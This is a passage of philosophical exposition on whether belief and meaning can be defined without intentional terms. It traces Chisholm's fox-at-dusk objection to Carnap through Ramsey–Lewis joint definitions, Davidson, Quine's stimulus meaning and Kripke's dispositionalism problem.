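Carnap can answer both examples, because they rely only on actual encounters and his definition was about what Karl *would* say. Karl would call most of the foxes he might meet "Fuchs", and he would presumably call a unicorn "Einhorn". This seems a good reply to the examples as Chisholm gave them, but it is hard to say what counts as a majority of possible encounters. Karl could meet a fox at any distance and in any light, and how often he would recognise it depends on how these cases are weighted. Suppose they are weighted by how likely the speaker is to encounter them. Then a night watchman who sees foxes only in the dark, and usually takes them for dogs, would mean something different by "Fuchs" from his neighbour who works by day, even though they learned the word in the same classroom. A philosopher could count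 only the encounters in good light, but that would replace the majority count with an appeal to ideal conditions, which has problems of its own.

### The repair by belief

Chisholm thought the obvious repair was to mention what Karl believes. The intension of a predicate for X becomes the condition "which X must believe an object y to fulfill" for X to be willing to ascribe the predicate to y. This fits all ten of Karl's answers without ad hoc adjustments. He said yes to the fox because he believed it to be a dog, and no to the distant dog because he believed it to be a sheep. It also gives the right meaning for "Einhorn". Karl applied the word to the horse because he believed it to be a unicorn, so the word means unicorn and does not apply to the horse.

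Chisholm seems to have thought this roughly correct as an account of meaning. He wrote that when we say people use a word to refer to something, at least part of what we mean is that they use it to express what they know or believe about that thing. In *The Primacy of the Intentional*, he later made this a general principle that we should explain the reference of language by the directedness of thought. "Pferd" refers to horses insofar as people use it to express thoughts about horses. He observed there that most contemporary philosophers of language went in the opposite direction, starting with the words.

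For anyone who hopes to define belief by means of language, though, the repair is useless. Such a person would have to reason like this:

- Karl believes that there is a dog in the garden because he is disposed to accept a sentence that means that there is a dog in the garden.
- The sentence means this partly because "Hund" has a certain intension for Karl.
- "Hund" has that intension because Karl is willing to apply it to the things he believes to be dogs.

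The explanation of belief ends by mentioning belief. Each of the three statements may well be true, and together they may correctly describe how belief and meaning are connected. But they don't remove the intentional terms, so they give no reason to reject Brentano's thesis.

The repair does less harm to Carnap's original purpose, since he was answering Quine, not Brentano. A definition of synonymy can mention belief without being circular, as long as belief is not then defined by synonymy. But Quine had asked for behavioural criteria, so Carnap would still need to give one for belief. In his answer, Carnap accepted that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes" and, as Ambrus reports, treated belief as a theoretical term, whose meaning is not completely fixed by stimuli and behaviour.

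### Why Carnap could not set errors aside

Carnap listed Karl's mistakes among the ordinary uncertainties in finding a word's extension, and pointed out that nobody rejects the concepts of an empirical science because its results are uncertain. This is a good defence of using Karl's responses as a test for the extension. A thermometer hanging in the sun may read 30 °C when the air is at 20 °C. The reading is wrong because the air has a temperature independent of the thermometer, and someone who notices the sun can move the instrument or correct for the error. But if we define the temperature of the air as this thermometer's reading, then 30 °C is correct, and sunlight on the glass makes the air warmer by definition.

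We can treat Karl's answers as evidence of what "Hund" means or as what its meaning consists in. If they are evidence, his yes to the fox is misleading, and a sensible linguist will discount it. If the meaning consists in his answers, the yes cannot be misleading, because there is no separate meaning for it to misrepresent.

Carnap moved between these two views even before he discussed intensions. He first described the extension of "Hund" for Karl within a region as the class of things there to which Karl is willing to apply the word. That description includes the fox in the extension. A few lines later he allowed that a factual error by Karl may lead a linguist to accept wrongly that "Hund" denotes a given thing for Karl. That makes sense only if the word can fail to denote something to which Karl is willing to apply it.

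Carnap was entitled to assume, in arguing against Quine and White, that the linguist gets extensions right. But his definition of intension is based on what Karl is willing to say, including his mistakes, rather than on an extension from which the linguist has already removed them.

A larger sample would not make the mistakes disappear either. If Karl sometimes said "Hund" by a slip of the tongue, a longer record would probably show no pattern in those answers. But his mistake about the fox is systematic, because foxes look like dogs in poor light. He will probably say yes to the next one as well, so a longer record would give stronger evidence for the contrived condition.

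Carnap's second method, structure analysis, would not separate the robot's mistakes from its other answers either. Suppose the robot's organ of sight distinguishes foxes from dogs poorly in weak light. An investigator who has the blueprint will correctly calculate that the robot affirms "dog" of a fox at dusk. He then knows everything about the robot's disposition, but nothing in the calculation marks this answer as a mistake.

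### The best defence of the definition

Carnap offered his formula only "roughly", "leaving subtleties aside", and said he would disregard Karl's errors. So the fairest reading of the paper is probably that the definition applies only to a Karl who makes no factual errors. But Karl's factual error in the example is that he believes the fox to be a dog. A definition that excludes factual errors therefore mentions belief after all, unless someone can describe such errors in other terms.

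A stronger defence is that Carnap could define the intension by Karl's answers to descriptions alone. When the linguist asks Karl about an animal like a horse with a single horn in its forehead, Karl doesn't have to recognise anything, because the linguist has told him what the animal is like. If the linguist described an animal with a fox's narrow muzzle, bushy tail and slit pupils, Karl would refuse to call it a "Hund", however bad he is at recognising foxes in a wood. His lack of experience with foxes and unicorns would not matter either. For the robot, a punched card at input B replaces the object at A, and the description on the card is the same in any light. Carnap also allowed the robot to abstain when it has not observed enough. A more careful Karl might likewise have said at dusk that he couldn't tell.

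This defence greatly weakens the fox as an objection to Carnap's *procedure*. A linguist who asks the right questions can find out that Karl's "Hund" does not cover foxes, and that is most of what Carnap wanted to show against Quine. The definition still has two problems. First, Karl can misunderstand a description, as Carnap knew, or take a picture of a fox for a picture of a dog. His answer then depends on what he took the linguist to be describing or showing. Second, the words in the descriptions need intensions too. In Carnap's procedure the linguist interprets the first words by pointing at things, and Karl can be mistaken about what the linguist points at. Under a yellow lamp he may call a blue cloth "grün" (green). Such mistakes are perhaps rarer than mistakes about animals, but the definition has to work for these basic words to work for the others.

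Letting Karl abstain when he is unsure does not solve the problem. In Chisholm's example he has no doubts, and he is willing to answer yes even though that answer is wrong.

### The same failure in definitions of belief and expectation

Three years before Carnap published his definition, Chisholm (1952) used mistakes of this kind in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* to argue against an attempt to define what it is for one thing to be a sign of another. In *Perceiving* he used them against a definition of expectation. He chose expectation because it is one of the simplest intentional phenomena and seemed to him the most likely to be definable without intentional terms. If it could be defined that way, one could perhaps define believing in terms of it.

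The idea came from experiments with animals. A dog that has often heard a bell before its meals is affected by the sound. If food follows, the food satisfies or "fulfils" the state that the bell produced. If no food follows, its absence "disrupts" the state, and the dog is surprised. Chisholm hoped that one could explain these two terms physiologically, for instance by reinforcement and shock. The definition would then be that S expects an event E if S is in a bodily state b that meets at least one of two conditions:

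- fulfilment of b would follow if and only if E occurred;
- disruption of b would follow if and only if E did not occur.

Chisholm granted that this might be true of the dog. He then applied it to a man called Jones, who expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. If Jones meets her but takes her for someone else, the event he expected has occurred, yet he is disappointed. If he meets a stranger whom he takes for his aunt, he is satisfied although the event has not occurred. Adding that Jones must *perceive* that the woman is his aunt does not solve the problem. Light from her reached his eyes even when he failed to recognise her, so "perceive" has to mean that he takes her to be his aunt, and taking is an intentional notion that the definition of expectation was supposed to help explain.

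The definition needs more qualifications. Jones may go to the railway station believing it is the bus terminal. If his aunt is there, he may be surprised, and if she isn't, he may find just what he expected of the bus terminal. So the definition has to mention where he believes he is. If he stays only briefly and doesn't much care about his aunt, he may feel nothing either way. We could require that he *look for* her, but that is another intentional term, and a stronger desire may still distract him.

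Other theorists had explained signs as substitutes. On their view, the bell is a sign of food because it affects the dog as food would. Chisholm asked how similar the effects have to be. If the bell needs to share only *some* effects with food, everything is a sign of everything, since all stimuli cause some nerve activity. If it has to share *all* of them, the dog must start to eat the bell, as the American philosopher Charles Morris had noted. If it has to have effects that *only* food can have, only food can be a sign of food.

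Hans Reichenbach, another leading logical empiricist, applied this approach to mistaken perception in *Elements of Symbolic Logic* (1947). In Chisholm's paraphrase, a person takes something to be a dog if he is in some bodily state that he is always in when a dog stimulates his senses. This would explain Karl's mistake, since a fox might put him into the same state. But being alive is also a bodily state, and Karl is always alive when a dog stimulates his senses. The definition therefore implies that he takes something to be a dog whenever he is alive.

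Reichenbach replied, in effect, that S must have *all* the neural properties that the laws of nature require him to have whenever a dog stimulates his senses, so being alive is not enough. But Karl has all of these properties every time a dog stimulates his senses, so he can never fail to take a dog for a dog. Of his two mistakes in the ten encounters, the amended definition therefore allows the one about the fox but makes the one about the distant dog impossible. Chisholm also considered limiting the definition to states that S is always in when a dog stimulates him and cannot be in otherwise. He remarked that nobody knew enough physiology to tell whether anyone is ever in such a state. This limit would also make the mistake about the fox impossible, because a fox could never produce the state.

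Braithwaite's definition of belief by successful action has a similar weakness, although Chisholm's example of people who go over Niagara Falls does not illustrate it very well. A defender of Braithwaite could reply that deep water at least makes survival likelier than shallow water would, so going over the falls does "tend" to serve their wish to survive if they are right about the depth. A mistake like Jones's is harder to accommodate. For example, a commuter who wants to get to work might rightly believe that the 8:15 train is running, but walk to the bus terminal because he takes it for the railway station. The walk does not help him whether or not the train is running. By Braithwaite's definition, his action therefore does not show that he believes the train is running, although that belief made him set out. To get the right answer, we also have to mention his belief about which building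 is the station.

C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards had suggested in *The Meaning of Meaning* that human belief might be analysable into simple expectations like those of animals. Chisholm allowed that someone might yet carry out this analysis, but he thought the presumption lay with Brentano until then. Chisholm may have conceded too much about animals, since a dog can fail to recognise food just as Jones can fail to recognise his aunt. If someone gives a dog its dinner in a sealed tin, food has arrived, but the dog will probably react as if none had. So even in the case of the bell, the definition may need a clause about what the dog takes the thing in its bowl to be.

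## Carnap's concession: defining belief and meaning together

By Chisholm's account, Carnap conceded in his reply, "On Some Concepts of Pragmatics" (1955), that the definition of intension Chisholm had attacked was oversimplified, and that one should define "designates" in terms of "believes". Explaining designation by belief would be circular if belief were also explained by designation, but Carnap no longer wanted to explain belief that way. He took "believes" to be a theoretical term, which gets its meaning from its place in a theory and only partly from observation. Physicists treat tracks in a cloud chamber as good evidence of electrons without defining "electron" as a kind of track, and Carnap thought that assent was related to belief in much the same way.

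### Belief as a theoretical term

Carnap used "pragmatics" for the empirical study of the languages people actually speak. In his reply he proposed a framework for a theoretical pragmatics whose basic concepts included belief, intension, utterance and assertion. These concepts do not always apply together. A man who says "Hund" in his sleep utters the word but asserts nothing. A liar asserts what he does not believe, and Karl can believe that there is a dog in the garden without saying so. An observer hears only utterances. To infer a belief from an utterance, he has to assume that the speaker is making an assertion, that he is sincere, and that his words have a certain intension for him.

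Ambrus reads the reply as an admission that verbal and bodily symptoms alone will never pick out a belief, and that one must also mention the person's other inner states, such as his further beliefs and his intentions. Carnap had called belief a theoretical construct a year earlier, in a reply to the logician Alonzo Church, and he claimed to have already thought so when he wrote *Meaning and Necessity* in 1947. He said he had not noticed then that this affected his analysis of belief sentences. He included both replies in the enlarged edition of the book, along with the paper that Chisholm had criticised.

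Historians usually credit the idea to a 1956 essay by Wilfrid Sellars. Ambrus points out that Carnap had it earlier, and that Carnap reported it was already the dominant view among logical empiricists.

Carnap explained how theoretical terms get their meaning in "The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts" (1956). On his account, a theory consists of postulates, which connect the theoretical terms with one another, and correspondence rules, which connect some of those terms with terms for observable things. Without the rules, the postulates are formulas with no interpretation. The rules give the theoretical terms only a partial meaning, which scientists can revise when they get new results.

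Carnap also had a test for whether a sentence containing a theoretical term has scientific meaning. As Ambrus sets it out, the sentence must help to imply an observation when combined with other sentences of the theory, even if it implies none by itself. "Karl believes that this animal is a dog" passes the test. By itself, it implies nothing about what Karl will do, but if we add that "Hund" means dog for him and that he wants to answer truthfully, it implies that he will say yes when asked "Hund?". His yes is then evidence of the belief, not what the belief consists in.

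Ambrus argues that this view answers Chisholm. When we work out what Karl believes, we may rely on his other beliefs, for example that he is looking at something with the properties of a dog. The fox then no longer seems to be a counterexample, since Karl's "yes" does not settle by itself what "Hund" means. But the answer is incomplete until someone writes down the theory. Ambrus notes that Carnap needs psychological laws about belief that can be stated as axioms. Carnap's later papers on theoretical terms discuss only physics. Any such theory may also still contain the circularity Chisholm objected to, since it connects belief with meaning and meaning with belief.

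### Two unknowns in one theory

Two things can be explained in terms of each other without circularity. For example, neither x + y = 10 nor x − y = 4 is enough to find x without knowing y, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had found a way to do something similar with a whole theory. One writes the theory as a single long sentence, replaces each theoretical term with a variable, and adds at the front that there are things for which the sentence holds. The result is called a Ramsey sentence. Carnap arrived at much the same method independently. According to Ambrus, he came to Ramsey's essay through a paper by Carl Hempel, then found that he owned a copy with his own notes in the margins.

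The American philosopher David Lewis applied the method to the mind, presenting his version as a modification of Carnap's. The theory he used was everyday psychology, the commonplaces people use to explain one another. For example, someone who wants a thing and believes that he must do something to get it does it. Lewis thought of a mental state as an inner state with a typical causal role. Stimuli and other mental states cause it, and it causes behaviour and further mental states. He also dropped Carnap's requirement that the remaining vocabulary be observational, and required only that it be "old", meaning that we already understand it.

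A toy theory about Karl shows how this works. Let B be the state of believing that the animal in front of him is a dog, and let M be the state in him that makes "Hund" mean dog for him. The theory has three lines:

1. Karl is in B when, and only when, an animal sends a dog-like pattern of light to his eyes.
2. Karl acquired M when his teachers said "Hund" while pointing at dogs.
3. When someone asks Karl "Hund?", M and B together cause him to say yes, and M without B causes him to say no.

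A dog-like pattern here is the kind that a dog produces close up in daylight. To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace B with x and M with y: there are states x and y such that Karl is in x when, and only when, an animal sends a dog-like pattern to his eyes; he acquired y in those lessons; and when someone asks him "Hund?", y and x together cause a yes and y without x causes a no. If we abbreviate everything after "such that" as T(x, y), Lewis's method defines both terms at once:

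- B is the x that belongs to the only pair ⟨x, y⟩ for which T(x, y) is true;
- M is the y that belongs to that same pair.

Neither definition mentions the other term, so there is no circle between them.

The theory also gives the right account of Karl's ten encounters. The fox at dusk sends a dog-like pattern to his eyes, so he is in B and says yes. The distant dog sends a sheep-like pattern, so he is not in B and says no. M stays the same throughout, so Karl's mistakes are mistakes of belief and his word keeps its meaning, a distinction Carnap's 1955 definition could not make.

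Three lines are too few to pick out a single pair, however. Suppose that the dog-like pattern produces a state x₁ early in Karl's visual system, and that x₁ then produces a state x₂ deeper in his brain, which leads him to answer yes. Both states occur when the pattern does, and both help to cause the answer, so two pairs make T true. As Ambrus reports Lewis's condition, B and M then refer to nothing. A longer theory, with a looser first line, could exclude x₁ by adding that beliefs usually last after the believer shuts his eyes, and that they combine with other beliefs, so that Karl crosses the road if he also believes that this dog bites. A state early in the visual system presumably does neither.

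A harder problem is to determine what the belief is about. A rival theorist could write down the same three lines but say that B is the belief that the animal is "a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk", and that M makes "Hund" mean this. His theory would have the same Ramsey sentence, because the variables replace his terms too. The two theorists would pick out the same pair of states in Karl and disagree only about their content. So the toy theory identifies which state Karl's belief is, but doesn't establish that it is a belief about dogs.

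More laws would help here as well. People tend to give up a belief when they learn something incompatible with it. If Karl walks up to the animal and sees that it is a fox, he gives up his earlier belief. That makes sense if he believed it was a dog, but not on the rival's reading, which says his belief already allowed for the animal being a fox seen at dusk.

These further laws raise a problem, though, because they hold for any content. For example, someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will tend to believe that q. A Ramsey sentence for such laws replaces "believes" with a variable, but it still seems to need propositions as the things people believe. This doesn't bring back the word "believes", so it doesn't support Brentano. Quine would still have objected, since propositions were among the notions he wanted explained.

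### Davidson's interpreter

The American philosopher Donald Davidson approached the same two unknowns without trying to identify states in the speaker's head. Like Carnap's linguist, his "radical interpreter" begins without knowing what the speaker's words mean, and he doesn't know what the speaker believes either. He can find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But if Karl assents to "Das ist ein Hund" ("That is a dog") in front of a fox, his assent alone doesn't show whether his word "Hund" covers foxes or he has mistaken the fox for something else.

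Davidson's interpreter therefore assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, especially about things in plain view. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, a slightly misleading name because the interpreter makes the assumption out of necessity, not kindness. If he allowed that Karl might be wrong about nearly everything, any pattern of assent would be compatible with any meaning.

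Karl's ten encounters show that charity can't be a simple count of true beliefs. An interpreter who only minimised Karl's errors would choose the contrived meaning "a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk" over "dog", because it makes all ten of Karl's answers right.

Davidson wanted an interpreter to prefer attributing mistakes he can explain, not just to count errors, and a fox at dusk is easy to mistake for a dog. The interpreter also has to make sense of everything else Karl says. Karl presumably holds true "Füchse sind keine Hunde" ("Foxes are not dogs"), and when the animal comes closer he says "Das war kein Hund" ("That wasn't a dog"). On the contrived reading both sentences are false, so Karl avoids two errors about animals in bad light but makes new ones about what he can see perfectly well. Davidson's interpreter therefore concludes, as we ordinarily would, that "Hund" means dog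 and that Karl made a mistake.

Other cases are less clear. The raccoon dog, in German *Marderhund*, is a wild animal more closely related to foxes than to dogs. Suppose Karl looks at one for several minutes in daylight, so that poor light can't explain a mistake, calls it a "Hund", and never takes this back. One interpreter says that "Hund" means dog and that Karl has a false belief about the animal, while another says that Karl's word covers raccoon dogs and that he is right.

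Carnap's questions about possible cases could help the linguist choose between the two interpretations. The linguist can ask what Karl would call the animal if zoologists told him that it was closer to foxes. If he would withdraw the word, he was probably mistaken, and if he would keep it, the word probably covers raccoon dogs. But Karl may have no answer. Then both interpretations fit everything he says and would say, because the difference in the beliefs they attribute to him makes up for the difference in meaning.

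Davidson accepted that some choices of this kind remain open. He compared them to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two interpreters disagree about whether Karl has made a mistake, while Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature are compatible. If belief and meaning consist only in what an interpreter could find out, there is no fact about whether Karl is wrong about the raccoon dog. That is tolerable for an animal he has hardly thought about. It would be much less tolerable for the fox at dusk, but there his own correction gives the interpreter evidence.

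Davidson did not try to eliminate intentional terms. His evidence already includes one kind of belief, since to hold a sentence true is to have a belief about it. This kind is convenient because an interpreter can often tell that Karl accepts a sentence before knowing what it means. Ambrus notes that Davidson was among those who doubted that the commonplaces about belief and desire could be scientific laws. If Davidson was right, Carnap could not have had the theory he needed, although Lewis might still have managed with rough generalisations about typical causes and effects.

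### Chisholm and Sellars on which comes first

Chisholm held that thought had to come before meaning. In *Perceiving*, he quoted the logical empiricist Moritz Schlick's remark that meaning "must be bestowed upon" a sentence. He also quoted the philosopher John Hospers, who compared the meaning of a sentence to moonlight. The moon has no light without the sun, so to analyse its light we have to go to the sun.

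Chisholm argued about this with Sellars in letters they published in 1957. According to Tsuchiya, in *Meaning and Intentionality*, both denied that one could translate talk of thinking and believing into a language that describes only behaviour. They disagreed about statements of meaning such as "'Hund' means dog". Chisholm wanted to analyse these in terms of the intentionality of thoughts, while Sellars held that one could analyse them without mentioning thoughts.

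Sellars thought, roughly, that an English speaker learns from "'Hund' means dog" that "Hund" does in German what "dog" does in English. German speakers respond to dogs with it, infer from it that something is an animal, and so on. We can describe this role first and then introduce thoughts as theoretical states, modelled on spoken sentences, which explain why people speak as they do. Karl makes a mistake when he sincerely responds to a fox with "Hund", because that is not the right response to a fox in German.

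Chisholm could reply that German noises have a role only because German speakers use them to say what they think. Sellars could accept this, because thoughts might produce speech even if we understand what thoughts are by comparing them with speech. Similarly, a virus causes mosaic disease in tobacco plants, but biologists knew the disease first and formed the concept of a virus to explain it. So part of the dispute is about whether speech depends on thought or the reverse, and part is about which concept we can explain without the other. Hospers's comparison supports Chisholm only on the first part.

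Chisholm later made the stronger claim that it is also simpler to explain things in his order. In *The Primacy of the Intentional*, Chisholm asked whether we should begin with "John believes that x is a horse" and work towards "John uses N to designate x", or the other way round. He thought we could decide only by seeing which order gives the simpler set of concepts. His own scheme has three undefined intentional terms, "attributing", "considering" and "endeavoring". To believe something, on this account, is at bottom to attribute a property to oneself. Beliefs about other things come in by way of a relation:

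x indirectly attributes the property F to y if there is a relation R such that x bears R to y and to nothing else, and x directly attributes to himself the property of bearing R to exactly one thing, which is F.

Suppose the fox at dusk is the only animal Karl is looking at. He attributes to himself the property of looking at exactly one animal, a dog. Since that animal is the fox, he indirectly attributes to the fox the property of being a dog. His belief is about the fox because he is looking at it, and it is false because the fox is not a dog. The word "Hund" plays no part in this, which seems an advantage, because a small child who has not learned the word could presumably make the same mistake.

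Chisholm's scheme explains how a belief about a fox can be false, but only to someone who already understands "attributes". Chisholm did not claim otherwise. He also presented a choice between two orders of definition, and a joint definition in Lewis's style follows neither. If the comparison is about simplicity, the joint definition has the advantage of leaving no intentional term undefined, but it needs a psychological theory that nobody has written out in full, while Chisholm wrote his definitions in a few pages.

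### Whether the intentional terms disappear

Only some versions of a joint definition remove intentional terms. Davidson keeps them, and so does Carnap's 1956 account, since a partly interpreted term is still a term of the theory. The Ramsey sentence contains neither "believes" nor "means", but Carnap would not have concluded that beliefs do or don't exist. According to Ambrus, Carnap regarded a physical theory and its Ramsey sentence as two formulations with the same observable consequences, and thought scientists could choose between them for convenience. Ambrus has to assume that Carnap would have treated belief the same way.

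Lewis's version comes closest to refuting Brentano. If exactly one set of Karl's brain states fits the theory, then his beliefs are among those states, and we can say which ones they are without using "believes". Chisholm's argument that appealing to belief cannot repair the account works only if the terms are defined one at a time, so it does not rule out defining them together.

Whether this succeeds depends on the remaining vocabulary. Some of it is harmless. Carnap's robot shows how to describe asking and answering as input and output, which addresses a critic who says they are intentional. The "dog-like pattern" in the first line of the toy theory causes more trouble. It was the pattern a dog produces close up in daylight, but why not the pattern a dog produces from far away? With that choice, B would be the state Karl is in when he takes something for a sheep, and the theory would count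 that state as his belief that there is a dog in front of him.

The natural answer, that Karl recognises dogs when they are close and the light is good, uses the intentional term "recognises". Chisholm remarked that every theory of meaning must sooner or later appeal to perception, and that many seem to fail at that point. A theorist can choose suitable conditions for "Hund" alone, but a general definition of belief needs a rule for choosing them for any speaker and any word. For words like "Hund", the theorist must say when Karl is well placed to tell a dog from a fox, without saying that these are the conditions in which he believes the truth. "Einhorn" needs a different treatment because there are no unicorns to see, so its meaning presumably has to come from its connections with words for horses and horns.

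## Attempts to exclude mistakes without mentioning belief

Karl says yes to the fox at dusk just as he does to a dog. Chisholm would have distinguished the two answers by what Karl believes about each animal. From 1960, philosophers who wanted to avoid the term "belief" looked for the difference in, for example, the light that reaches Karl's eyes, the conditions in which he looks, or the way he learned the word.

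### Quine's stimulus meaning

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. A native says "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and the linguist wants to know whether to translate this as "Rabbit". Like Carnap's linguist, he asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes the answers. Quine matched the answers with stimulations, however, rather than with objects as Carnap had. For sight, a stimulation is the pattern of light that falls on the eyes over a short time.

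Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of classes:

- A stimulation σ is in the affirmative class if there is another stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent from the sentence if asked after σ′, and would assent if then given σ and asked again.
- The negative class has the same definition with "assent" and "dissent" exchanged.

The definition requires a change of answer because people assent to some sentences whatever is in front of them. A native who knows that someone is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, unprompted by anything he sees at the time. Some stimulations, such as a very poor glimpse, belong to neither class.

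Quine pointed out that the stimulation can stay the same if someone replaces the rabbit with a counterfeit. The same is true when a fox looks like a dog in bad light. The pattern of light reaching Karl's eyes is in the affirmative class for "Hund", whichever animal it comes from. Chisholm's argument no longer applies, because he needed the fox itself to meet the condition for being a "Hund", and Quine's condition applies to patterns of light. Karl can also say yes to a fox at dusk and no to the same fox at noon without conflict, since the patterns differ.

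This works rather well for translation. An English speaker standing next to Karl would probably take the fox for a dog too, so the same pattern is in the affirmative class for "Dog". Mistakes that both speakers make cancel out when the linguist compares the two words. Quine noted that his method also shares an advantage of Carnap's, because some stimulations would prompt assent to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?", although neither creature exists. Quine's linguist can also begin before knowing enough of the language to describe imaginary animals.

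But stimulus meaning doesn't settle which animals a word is true of. If a dog and a fox send the same light to the eye, nothing in the stimulus meaning of "Hund" makes a yes right for one and wrong for the other. Quine accepted this. As long as the linguist only matches stimulations, he can't dismiss the native's answers as false, except occasionally to keep his translations simple. Once he has learned the language as a child would, he can argue with the native about rabbits, but he is then judging the answers as a speaker of the language himself. Quine didn't regard this as a defect, because he thought that questions about what a word refers to make sense only within a language we already use. But stimulus meaning doesn't explain what makes Karl's answer a mistake.

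Stimulus meaning also depends on what the speaker believes. A native who has just seen rabbits nearby will assent to "Gavagai?" when the grass moves, but a linguist who hasn't seen them would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine also imagined a "rabbit-fly", an insect that lives near rabbits and is easy to spot from a distance. All the natives know about the fly, so comparing several natives won't filter out the influence of that knowledge. Quine doubted that any experiment could separate what a word means from what everyone who uses it knows.

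"Bachelor" is an extreme case. People assent to it on seeing a face, but only because they know the man, so two speakers with different friends have very different stimulus meanings for it. For any one speaker, "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" still have the same stimulus meaning. Quine was content to call them synonyms, but he denied that their stimulus meaning was their meaning. He treated stimulus meaning as a reasonable account of meaning only for what he called observation sentences, on which speakers in the same situation agree. "Red" is close to an ideal observation sentence, and "Rabbit", like "Hund", is somewhat further from it.

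### A closer look

A simpler defence leaves the set of animals unchanged but counts only some of Karl's answers. Karl called the fox a "Hund" at dusk, but he would take it back if he walked up to it. So a theorist might propose that "Hund" applies, for Karl, to whatever he would call a "Hund" after looking as closely as he liked in good light. This gives the right result for both of his mistakes, because he would withdraw his yes to the fox and his no to the distant dog. The definition also mentions only what he would say.

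*Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* defends a view of this kind. It adapts a suggestion by the British philosopher Simon Blackburn that a person's "extended" dispositions to use a word fix its extension. It maintains that for many ordinary words, nobody could coherently be disposed to make systematic mistakes. That is plausible for "red". If someone looked at a cloth for as long as he wished, in every kind of light, and still called it red, it would be hard to say what his mistake was.

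With animals, however, looking closer can make Karl's answer worse. Suppose he sees a dog in a zoo and says "Hund". He then goes nearer and reads a sign that says "Fuchs", because the keepers moved the animals that morning and forgot to change the signs, so he withdraws his correct answer. The theorist could say that reading signs doesn't count as looking, but Karl's neighbour might tell him the wrong thing, or he might remember a misleading picture in a book. In each case something gives Karl a false belief, which is what the theorist wanted to avoid saying.

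The dispositionalist could reply that Karl hasn't looked far enough, and that he would know about the signs if he had all the relevant information. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, discusses a similar proposal by Michael Johnson and Jennifer Nado, and objects that "relevant information" seems to presuppose meaning. This seems right, because the animal's ancestry is relevant to whether it is a "Hund" if the word means "dog", but not if it means "animal that looks like a dog".

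Berg also argues that if Karl's dispositions made "Hund" cover foxes, he would be irrational to change his mind when he learned what foxes look like. This second argument is weaker because, under the proposal, Karl's readiness to change his mind is one of the dispositions that fix the meaning, so "Hund" never covered foxes.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the problem into one about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). As Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, explains it, Kripke imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he used to mean something else by "+", namely *quus*:

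x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If he meant quus, he should have answered 5 to be consistent. All his past sums fit both functions, so they don't show which one he meant. The natural reply is that he *would have* answered 125 if anyone had asked him earlier. Kripke called this view dispositionalism and, as Jackman reports, raised at least three objections to it.

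The first is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. For example, a man who regularly forgets to carry works out 68 + 57 by adding 8 and 7, writing down 5 and forgetting the 1. He then adds 6 and 5 and writes 11, which gives 115. All his answers match another function, the sum without carrying, which agrees with addition only when no column except the leftmost comes to ten or more. If he means whatever function his dispositions match, he means this one, and 115 is correct. The contrived function fits the man's sums for the same reason that, in Chisholm's fox example, "a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk" fits Karl's answers.

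Kripke's second objection was that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. A dispositionalist can reply that a person would give the sum if he lived long enough and had a bigger brain. Kripke answered that nobody knows what would happen to a person with extra brain matter. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, thought this unfair, because physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. But he added that not every idealisation is allowed. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't show that tortoises can outrun hares.

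Berg quotes a better reply from Kripke. Given a perfect brain, a man who meant addition would give the sum, but a man who meant quus would answer 5. So we can't define "ideal conditions" as those in which a person carries out what he meant unless we already know what he meant. The same is true of "Hund". Dusk is a bad time to recognise dogs, but it wouldn't be a problem for someone whose word meant "a dog seen close up or a fox seen at dusk". A theorist who chooses daylight because it suits the word is therefore relying on the word's meaning.

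Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, develops this into what he calls the problem of privilege. As Berg presents it, a dispositionalist has to explain why a man's answers when rested and sober fix what he means, while his answers when tired and drunk don't. The explanation must not be arbitrary or be that he gets things right when he is sober.

### What a speaker will say and what he ought to say

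Kripke's third objection was that meaning is "normative, not descriptive". If a man means addition by "+", then he *should* answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, if he wants to keep to what he meant, but it doesn't follow that he *will*.

Philosophers often confuse the objection from error with the objection that dispositions can't explain how we ought to use a word, but a theory could answer one and not the other. The objection from error is that a theory counts the wrong things as falling under a word. A theorist would answer it by finding conditions in which Karl says "Hund" in response to dogs and nothing else. Someone might still complain that this only describes Karl's behaviour in those conditions, and doesn't explain why he ought to use the word that way elsewhere. Blackburn takes a view of this kind in a passage that Boghossian quotes, where he says that dispositions must supply the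 standard for which function we mean, but can't explain what it is to be faithful to a rule.

Boghossian asked what a theory could still lack once it gets the extension right. He thought it should also show why a certain disposition deserves to be called a correctness condition, and he left open whether any theory could do this. For example, if the favoured conditions were those in which a person's mind works properly, they might supply a standard for how that person would ideally respond.

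The objection from what one ought to say seems the weaker of the two, because a standard of correctness doesn't by itself imply anything about what anyone ought to do. A map that shows a bridge where there is none is incorrect, whatever anyone does with it. A poacher who wants to send the gamekeeper away may call a fox a "Hund" on purpose. Given his aims, he ought to say this, but it is false, because "Hund" means dog for him as for everyone else. Berg's argument against dispositionalism and Chisholm's fox example both require only that some uses of a word are correct and others incorrect.

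### Boghossian's argument about background beliefs

According to Boghossian, a theorist who wants to repair the account must use some property M to pick out which of Karl's dispositions to say "Hund" are correct, and must describe M without intentional or semantic terms.

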